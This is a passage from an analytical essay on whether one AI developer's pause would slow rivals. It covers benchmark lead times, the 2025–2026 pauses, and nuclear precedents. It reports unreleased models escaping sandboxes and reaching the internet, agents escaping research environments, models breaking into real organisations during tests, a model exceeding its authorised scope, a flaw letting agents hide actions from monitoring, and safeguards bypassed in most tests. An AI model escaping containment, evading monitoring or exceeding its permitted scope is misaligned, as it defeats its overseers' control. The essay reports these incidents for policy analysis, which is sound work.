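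But a new leader often came from the same company as the old one. GPT-5, for example, lost first place to GPT-5 Pro, which is also OpenAI's. On Epoch's scores, OpenAI had the top model from April 2025 to June 2026, except for 23 days in late 2025 when Google's Gemini 3 Pro led. A company thinking about a pause needs to know how long *another* company would take to match it. The scores give these times for most of the leaders since GPT-5:

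| Leading model | Released | First model from another company to match its score | Days taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 103 |
| GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | October 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 70 |
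| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 84 |

The median is about nine weeks, which is only slightly longer than Epoch's figure and leaves very little time to negotiate anything. The exact numbers are somewhat unreliable, because Epoch counts any higher score as a new leader and many of the differences are smaller than the margin of error. All the companies in the table are large American ones, so a pause planned with only China in mind would overlook the nearest followers.

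### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models matter more for the fear that some later developer will be reckless, because their makers can't control who uses them. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026. For each day in that period, Epoch found the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. To allow for error, it resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. Epoch counted an open model as having caught up with an earlier leader if the open model beat that leader in at least 5% of the recalculations.

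This test is generous, because a model can pass it while probably being worse. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the gap grew to six months. The open models were also 8 points behind on the index, which would have taken the leaders about seven months to gain at Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year for frontier progress. Four months is therefore the low end of the range, and it is slightly longer than the three months Epoch had found for 2023 to October 2025.

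The gap between countries is similar. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have been seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months. This evidence overlaps with the evidence from open-weight models, because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

Cyber tests measure something closer to a dangerous ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), put two Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI matched each open model with the closed model that performed most like it and counted the months between their releases.

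It tested the models on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and on breaking into simulated networks. One example is a company network of about 20 computers, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did better on the short tasks than on the network. The other model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, got less far into the network than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier, so its gap on that test was longer than the headline figure.

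AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities. Its test networks had no active defenders, and its results do not predict whether open models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

How far behind a model is depends heavily on who measures it. Besides AISI, the American standards agency NIST tested GLM-5.2, in its *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*. The blogger yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used a different combined index, from the company Artificial Analysis, and looked for the first closed model that scored at least as high. The last row of the table applies the same rule to Epoch's scores.

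| Test of GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Closed model it matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, by yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Cyber tests, by NIST | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Short cyber tasks, by AISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Overall ability, by NIST | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Simulated networks, by AISI | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch's index | Gemini 3 Pro | 7 months |

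The shorter figures probably understate how far behind followers generally are. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve their public scores.

The figures from later in 2026 show no clear trend. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) gives that gap for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 could build complete working exploits by itself, five months after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview as the first model able to do so. Both can be right, since a model may be able to build exploits but be less good at it than Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and had predicted that this ability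 would spread.

The gap may disappear on a narrow enough task. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a November test by the Israeli firm A Security, in which GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash matched or beat five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI at finding flaws planted in web applications. But this was one company's test, and it included no Anthropic model.

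### How followers do it

Secrecy about methods has not kept leaders ahead for long. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and did not publish how it had trained them. By January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had a model, R1, that rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. DeepSeek then published its method and the model's weights, which spared the next follower much of the work.

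Other developers can also start from published weights. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports Z.ai's statement that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and owes all its gains to post-training, the further training of a finished base model. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 only two months after GLM-5.2. Another laboratory could download GLM-5.2 and try similar post-training without paying to train a base model.

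Followers also benefit because training a model to a given standard keeps getting cheaper. Epoch's tables include estimates of the number of computing operations that went into training some models. These pairs have similar scores, or a higher one for the later model:

| Earlier model | Operations | Later model | Operations | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 6 times in 21 months |
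| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | GLM-4.7 (December 2025) | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 7 times in 10 months |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 7 times in 8 months |

Three pairs picked from a long list can't establish a rate, and Epoch labels its estimate for GPT-5 speculative. The operation counts also exclude failed experiments and, if a follower learned from a leader's model, the computing that produced what it learned.

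Training one model on the outputs of another is called *distillation*. In late July 2026, less than a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were improperly distilling models, according to the Japanese site @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. Outsiders can't easily tell how much it contributes. Anthropic described stronger defences against it in October, and DeepSeek is reportedly struggling now that American companies hide more of their models' reasoning. If Chinese models fall further behind over the next year, distillation will look more important than it does now.

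A developer that never releases its system gives rivals no outputs to train on, but thieves could still take its weights. In 2023 Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had leaked the weights online. The leak is weaker evidence about an unreleased system, because the model was small and Meta had already shared it outside the company.

Followers can also hire the leader's staff. In 2025 Meta recruited Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, and researchers from OpenAI and other rivals. Meta's next major model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 and scored about as high on Epoch's index as OpenAI's best model from four months earlier. Meta also has enormous computing power, so the new hires don't fully explain this result. But if a cautious company pauses and its more ambitious researchers leave, they will take much of what they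 know with them.

### Why the leader stays ahead and the danger still spreads

Cheaper training helps the leader too. If a new method cuts the cost of a given result by a factor of seven, a follower can use it to reproduce last year's best model, while the leader can use it on a larger computer to build something better. The record for computing power at a single data centre has also doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The leader may therefore keep reaching each new level first.

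Even so, followers can still reach any fixed level of danger later. Suppose the leader has *R* times as much computing power as a follower when it reaches the dangerous level. If the computing power required falls by a factor of *f* each year, and the follower's own supply grows by a factor of *g*, the follower can get there after

ln *R* / ln(*fg*) years.

If *f* is 3, roughly the rate for the slowest pair in the table above, and *g* is 2, a follower with half the leader's computing power needs about five months to catch up. One with a tenth needs 15 months, and one with a hundredth needs two years and seven months. If *f* is 10, which is closer to the two more recent pairs, the follower with a hundredth needs about 18 months. Far more organisations can afford a hundredth of the leader's computing power than half of it, so looking only at the leader's nearest competitors greatly underestimates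 how fast the number of possible builders grows.

The formula assumes that efficient methods reach everyone and that computing power is the only obstacle. It also treats *f* as fixed, although a pause by the leader might slow the discovery of better methods. But running a finished model takes much less computing power than training one. According to Epoch AI, models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards in August 2025 matched the best models from a year or less earlier. *The Dangers of AGI* guesses that a Mythos-class model might run on a laptop in five years, which looks slow by comparison, though small models may do better on benchmarks than in practice.

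A model well behind the frontier can already do damage. In another study from October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests.

### Why the gap may widen

Chinese developers have trouble getting the best chips. Tom's Hardware reports that the United States has tightened its rules on Asian data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, and that Z.ai has allegedly delayed its releases as a result. Some of those data centres now have unused capacity, which suggests the rules are having an effect. Huawei's forthcoming chip does about a twenty-fifth as many calculations per second as Nvidia's Rubin when running a model. Tom's Hardware estimates that Chinese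 models, now three to six months behind American ones, could fall as much as nine months behind.

That is a forecast, and the evidence for it is mixed. The leading American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the leading Chinese one 47, but Artificial Analysis had recently changed its methods in a way that slightly disadvantaged Chinese models. A nine-month gap would also be well within the range Epoch has recorded since 2023. Chip restrictions do not slow the American companies, which have been matching each other every couple of months.

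The open-weight gap could also widen because developers stop publishing their best models. Meta released its Llama models openly but kept Muse Spark closed. @IT describes growing delays between announcing a model and releasing its weights, increasingly for commercial reasons rather than safety reviews. Withholding weights would slow criminals and small laboratories, but the developers would be as capable as before.

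Third, the leader's AI may speed up the leader's own research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Also in September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated research intern, a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that more than half of the system's successes on four- to eight-hour tasks needed human intervention.

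Both companies reported on themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Neither figure measures how much faster research is going. Suppose AI did 26% of a company's work instantly and did not help with the rest. The company would work about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74), and over a year it would gain about four months on a rival that had no such help, doubling a four-month lead. But rivals have AI systems too, and can often buy access to the leader's, so the gap would widen only to the extent that the leader's private systems are better than those its rivals can use. Epoch AI finds that the frontier on the index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, with no acceleration so far.

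### What nobody outside can measure

All these figures compare models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI warns that leading companies sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. For example, its tables list Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician as unreleased and without a score. If an open-weight model is four months behind the best public model, and the leader has a private model three months ahead of anything it has released, the real gap is seven months, provided the follower publishes everything immediately. If the follower is also holding back three months of progress, the gap is still four months.

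A first developer will tend to overestimate its lead, because it knows its own private system but sees only what its rivals have released. If the best rival model it can test is eight months behind its own, and the rival has three months of unreleased progress, the real lead is five months. A company that planned a six-month pause because it thought it had an eight-month lead would lose its lead before the pause ended.

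## What happened when AI developers held back

AI developers have withheld models or stopped training them several times since 2019. None of these systems was an AGI, and most of the pauses lasted only weeks. The relevant facts about each episode are what the developer withheld, for how long, and what its rivals did in the meantime, including whether any of them also held back.

### Two early cases

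In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a small version. The company feared people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Others caught up with GPT-2 in less than nine months. In June a student in Munich, Connor Leahy, said he had built a copy and would publish it, but he changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. In August two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a copy trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Leahy had held back as OpenAI had, but it took only one team that didn't to put a similar model online. GPT-2 was unusually easy to copy, though, because OpenAI had described its method in a paper.

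Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it, partly to avoid speeding up the race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November without waiting to see what Anthropic would do. Google and Microsoft soon announced their own chatbots, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. Anthropic's restraint may have delayed the chatbot boom by about half a year, but it did not prevent it. Anthropic still became one of the leading developers despite entering the market late, which is some evidence against the fear that a company that holds back once will permanently lose its influence.

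### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public because it was so good at hacking. It gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had anything similar. That month the UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview could complete the institute's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, and by May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed it too.

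OpenAI is very unlikely to have built GPT-5.5 in response to Anthropic's restraint, since a model of that kind takes months to plan and train. The restraint therefore neither hurried OpenAI nor slowed it down. It gave defenders about one month before GPT-5.5 came out and about five months before GLM-5.3 did. OpenAI can still ban dangerous customers from GPT-5.5, but GLM-5.3 is open-weight, so its developer can't stop dangerous users from running it.

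Anthropic's motives for delaying Mythos were probably mixed. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays a list of decisions, including the delay, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered as evidence of the company's good faith. thezvi agrees that these decisions cost Anthropic a lot, but thinks other considerations compelled several of them. Anthropic also continued the Mythos line, announcing Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*.

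### The promise Anthropic took back

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, whatever its rivals did. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that commitment.

Anthropic argues in its new policy that the world could become less safe if one developer paused to work on safety while others carried on without strong protections. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do alone from stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead.

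That exception covers most situations, because with rivals only about nine weeks behind, Anthropic could seldom be confident of a significant lead.

The reasoning is sound if rivals would continue at the same speed regardless. But a public promise to pause is one of the few things that might change what they do, as a visible pause can in Fudenberg and Koh's race models. Anthropic could have promised to pause whenever its main rivals did, and it would have lost nothing by this if nobody else paused.

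thezvi also relays a list of complaints from a critic, Nathan Calvin. It puts the dropped commitment beside $500 billion of computing deals and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Calvin adds that Anthropic has written a second, weaker safety framework with no binding rules on how it uses models internally. For anyone worried about AI that improves AI, this is a serious gap.

### OpenAI's pauses

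OpenAI paused frontier training, which went further than withholding a finished model. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that the company had done this and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

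In September another research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that models in development need especially strong containment because they may not have finished their safety training.

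The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI's rivals kept announcing models during all three episodes. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models from Google alone between mid-October and 18 November.

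| What OpenAI held back | When | What rivals announced meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | An experimental version of DeepSeek's V4 Flash |
| Training of its most capable models | About 20 September to 1 October | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon |
| The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | From October | Google's Gemini 4 models, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |

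The table supports the view that restraint binds only the developer that practises it, but less strongly than it appears to. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 about two days after OpenAI's September pause began. Training a model takes longer than that, and OpenAI had not yet announced the pause. The releases show that rivals did not withhold finished products while OpenAI paused. They provide little evidence about whether a longer pause would have led rivals to train more slowly, and outsiders can't see the training.

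Rivals also had so little time to respond that reciprocating was almost impossible. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, and the company did not tell the public about it until the fifth day. It did not announce until 23 October that training had resumed more than three weeks earlier.

Rivals also could not be sure what OpenAI had achieved. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several new weaknesses in the company's internal systems in a pilot review earlier that year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

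OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop, since a company whose models break out of their test environments can't be sure its own secrets are safe. The pauses are therefore a poor test of altruism, but a much less cautious developer might also have stopped after such an incident, if it had noticed.

### Asking everyone to slow down

In July, before any of these pauses, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes companies and countries as under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. The signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, in case the world needs them, but they do not ask anyone to slow down. They include Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines,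 added that he would like laboratories to start designing these tools voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

The statement is weak evidence against Karnofsky's claim that many developers don't want to slow down, because over a thousand of their employees want at least the option. But an employee gives up little by signing a request to the government, and most of the signatories don't decide how fast their companies develop AI.

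In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers had to slow the rate at which they improve their models. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face incident also worried him, because he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

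Amodei had not supported earlier calls for a pause. In March 2023 an open letter called on all laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and no leading laboratory did. Amodei still thinks a pause would have made little sense then, because developers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones they had. He argued that by 2026 they could learn a great deal from an extra year or two. If he is right, a pause of the same length can be much more useful at one time than at another, and a developer that uses up its lead too early may waste it.

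His plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to check whether it kept its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. Then democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* adds that he wanted limited antitrust exemptions so that companies could discuss safety, and that he preferred checkpoints to an open-ended pause. Once a model reached a certain level of capability, its developer would have to provide evidence that it was safe before taking it further.

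Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, having evaluators inside the company, which would not slow it down much. Such evaluators can show rivals that a company has stopped, but they don't force it to. Starting with them makes sense if the main obstacle is mistrust, but they do nothing to restrain a rival that doesn't want to slow down.

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was not persuaded that the whole industry had to slow down. He noted that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, which suggests he thinks each company can decide for itself when to hold back. Rendall and colleagues quote an August essay in which Zuckerberg stressed the importance of actions that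 "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

President Trump was blunter: Rendall and colleagues quote him as declaring, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Later that month he said the United States was not going to put on the brakes. He did sign a voluntary accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors. A company that slowed down in autumn 2026 therefore had no assurance that its government would make the others slow down too.

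### What became of the evaluators

Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, and Altman's promise that OpenAI would do the same is the clearest case of one developer copying another's safety measure. On 16 November, about nine weeks after that promise, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to study whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether the company would notice.

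thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but thought the terms fell short of the access that Altman had promised. OpenAI decides what each team gets according to what its evaluation needs. It can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

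Anthropic seems to have retreated somewhat too. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that neither company has given evaluators everything that "employee-like access" implies, because both have intellectual property to protect. That explanation is believable, and it suggests a limit on how far such a measure can spread, since rivals copied the part that posed little risk to them and held back where openness might have helped a competitor.

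It is also unclear how much credit Anthropic deserves. OpenAI announced the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge, so it might have hired evaluators anyway to satisfy the government. But Amodei's essay had proposed the idea more than two weeks before the accord, and may have influenced both the accord and the pledge.

### Anthropic's six weeks

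Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking skills and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks that summer. Its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, so its reason to stop was much the same as OpenAI's.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced a larger delay, moving the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Sambad English reports that the company also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited the internal use of one. Smaller research projects continued. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if Anthropic had not made enough progress on safety by January.

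Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and planned to move more than 100 others, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The company had found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. Amodei described the voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

He called the six-week delay very substantial because the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. If the next company is nine weeks behind, for example, a six-week delay would use up two-thirds of the lead. But he had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and six weeks is only about 6% to 12% of that time. A delay can therefore use up much of a company's lead while doing little to reduce the risk for everyone else.

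Anthropic also promised that, for 14 days after training any new model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on more capable ones. This was a first small step against full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human involvement. Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the offer was so inadequate it nearly left him speechless. He had earlier compared developers to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop the car, not just slow down.

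He imagines that six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days. The delay would be shorter because Anthropic could keep using its older model. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the company could still do half as much research during each wait as it would have done with the new model, so the six waits would delay it by about 42 days.

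A fixed wait becomes more restrictive as progress speeds up, presumably by design. Waiting 14 days makes little difference if a new generation takes six months, but if self-improving AI could produce one every day, a company that needed each model to build the next would be limited to about 26 generations a year. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and 90 days would lower that limit to four. Häggström is right that 14 days would do little to protect anyone. The longer wait could matter a great deal, but only if every leading developer had to observe it.

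### Cheap examples and expensive ones

Amodei calls his theory of how restraint spreads the "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. After a few do, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. He thinks customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

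His colleague Karnofsky expects a slowdown at Anthropic to help its rivals recruit. Each may be right about different people and practices. An engineer who cares about safety may prefer a company that tests its models well, while one who wants to work on the world's most powerful system may leave a company that stops building it. 80,000 Hours reports that Karnofsky wants frontier companies to develop safety measures that others can adopt without much burden, such as better ways to stop people from tricking a model into ignoring its rules. He doesn't expect a burdensome pause to spread in the same way.

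This fits the events of 2026 fairly well, since OpenAI copied the evaluators within about two months but had not publicly matched Anthropic's six-week delay when Amodei announced it. Amodei admits that the theory works best for the leading company, and that Anthropic speeds up the whole field by staying ahead. thezvi objects that this encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. If the industry's best safety practices are still inadequate, the improvement in safety does not make up for the faster race.

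On 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed common limits on how far AI may surpass people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports their complaint that OpenAI's September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that the company was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals kept to comparable standards. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if it became too much smarter than people. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and asked other developers to make the same commitment.

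Not everyone wants common limits. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, told his followers that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who could shut it down. According to Freedom Bunker, Le Pogam also feared that the large companies would write the rules and keep everyone else out. His suspicion is reasonable because the companies asking for limits are among the current leaders, although Amodei's proposed law would exempt smaller developers.

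### Did restraint cause any of this?

OpenAI paused in August and September, Anthropic delayed its next model in November, and on 30 November the leaders of both called for limits on everyone. Both companies had models break into other organisations' computers that summer, and both said AI was speeding up their research, so they may have been reacting to the same problems rather than to each other's restraint. If so, a later developer would pause when its own systems frightened it, and the example of OpenAI or Anthropic would make little difference.

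Anthropic may also have had financial motives for the delay. thezvi mentions that the company has filed to go public. A company in that position benefits from seeming careful, and it would also benefit from a law that slowed its competitors. Either motive could explain the delay without any influence from OpenAI, though the delay would still be real.

There are too few cases to rule out much. If each pause had a 30% chance of persuading some rival to pause as well, four independent pauses would all fail to persuade anyone about 24% of the time. A rival might also take two months to respond, and by then its decision would look unrelated to the original pause. A pause of 11 days, or even six weeks, gives observers little chance to distinguish a rival that is unmoved from one that is slow to respond.

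The 2022 chatbot and Mythos Preview support the worry that one developer's restraint does not stop the next. In both cases another company soon offered something comparable, and there is no sign that it considered holding back.

Three cases count against the argument that one developer's restraint may not stop another. Leahy kept his copy of GPT-2 to himself because people persuaded him to. OpenAI adopted a weaker version of Anthropic's evaluators. The two companies' delays in 2026 count only slightly, and only if OpenAI's example influenced Anthropic's decision. The restraint over Mythos Preview didn't stop OpenAI, but it gave defenders time, which counts against the stronger claim that restraint is useless.

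In all three cases, the followers already took the danger seriously. Leahy was willing to talk to OpenAI, and Altman and Amodei both say publicly that they fear what they are building. The worry is mainly about developers who don't take it seriously, and their record is less encouraging. Google kept releasing Gemini models while Anthropic's next model waited, and one of its managers had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Amodei himself does not rely on others following an example. Diario TI reports that he thinks voluntary rules are not enough, because a single company that ignored them could endanger the public.

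## Stopping later builders by force, deterrence or treaty

A developer who doesn't believe AGI is dangerous won't stop just because another developer has, so someone would have to force them to. Governments have tried to keep one another from building dangerous technologies since 1945. They have succeeded more than many people expected, but mostly with nuclear weapons, which are much harder to copy than software and have no commercial use.

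### Four years with the only bomb

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first. This is the closest case to a first developer with a long lead over a hostile follower. Some Americans wanted to use the lead. In January 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote that if America were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat.

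The government did nothing of the kind, partly because it had so little to attack with. In *The Origins of Overkill* (1983), the historian David Alan Rosenberg counts nine American atomic bombs in July 1946, thirteen a year later and fifty in July 1948. None was ready for use, assembling one took 39 men more than two days, and only about thirty bombers could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon studied the planned attack on 70 Soviet cities. It expected the attack to cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40% and kill up to 2.7 million people, but it did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender or the attack to keep the Soviet army out of Western Europe.

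Moral objections mattered too. NSC 68, the strategy paper that President Truman's advisers wrote in 1950, rejected a surprise attack because many Americans would find it repugnant and because it probably wouldn't work. Since both reasons weighed against attacking, we can't infer from this episode what a scrupulous government would do if it thought a first strike would succeed. The nuclear monopoly also didn't give Washington much power to coerce. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, more than a year before it had a bomb.

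The Americans also tried to negotiate. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, starting with the uranium mines. No country could veto punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never adopted.

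Each side's timetable required the other to trust it. The Soviets would have had to open their country to inspectors under Baruch's plan while the Americans still had bombs, and the Americans would have had to disarm under the Soviet plan before anyone could check what the Soviets were doing. An AI company that offered to lock up its best system once everyone else had accepted inspection would be making much the same offer as Baruch, and could expect a similar rejection. But a better timetable might not have helped. David Holloway argues in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Stalin, who had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, would have wanted his own bomb whatever the Americans did.

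The American lead in nuclear weapons was also shorter than American officials expected. Groves had guessed that the Soviets might need twenty years to build a bomb. In July 1949 the CIA thought mid-1953 the most likely date for their first test, but they tested one about eight weeks after that estimate. Groves had counted on a shortage of uranium and had tried to buy up the world's supply. The Soviets found ore in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Central Asia, and the spy Klaus Fuchs gave them the design of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. This is a discouraging precedent for holding back AI by controlling chips, because a follower who badly wants a scarce input will look harder for it than the leader expects.

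American restraint did not stop the Soviet Union from developing nuclear weapons, but the Soviet Union did not destroy the world with them. Stalin and his successors wanted to survive and could be deterred. This is somewhat reassuring about an AGI that follows a government's orders, but much less so about a misaligned AGI or a small group that doesn't fear retaliation.

### Bombing the follower's programme

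On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, because Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium. Iraq still had no bomb ten years later, when it lost the Gulf War and inspectors dismantled its nuclear programme, so the raid looks like a success.

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer reached a more mixed verdict in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011). Before the raid, Iraq was drifting towards a nuclear weapons option but had not committed itself to building a weapon, and the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. The raid led Saddam Hussein to start a secret weapons programme. The programme had to take a harder, slower technical route and its managers wasted a lot of time, but by 1991 Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Dan Reiter's 2005 study cites figures of about 400 staff in Iraq's nuclear programme before the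 raid and about 7,000 later.

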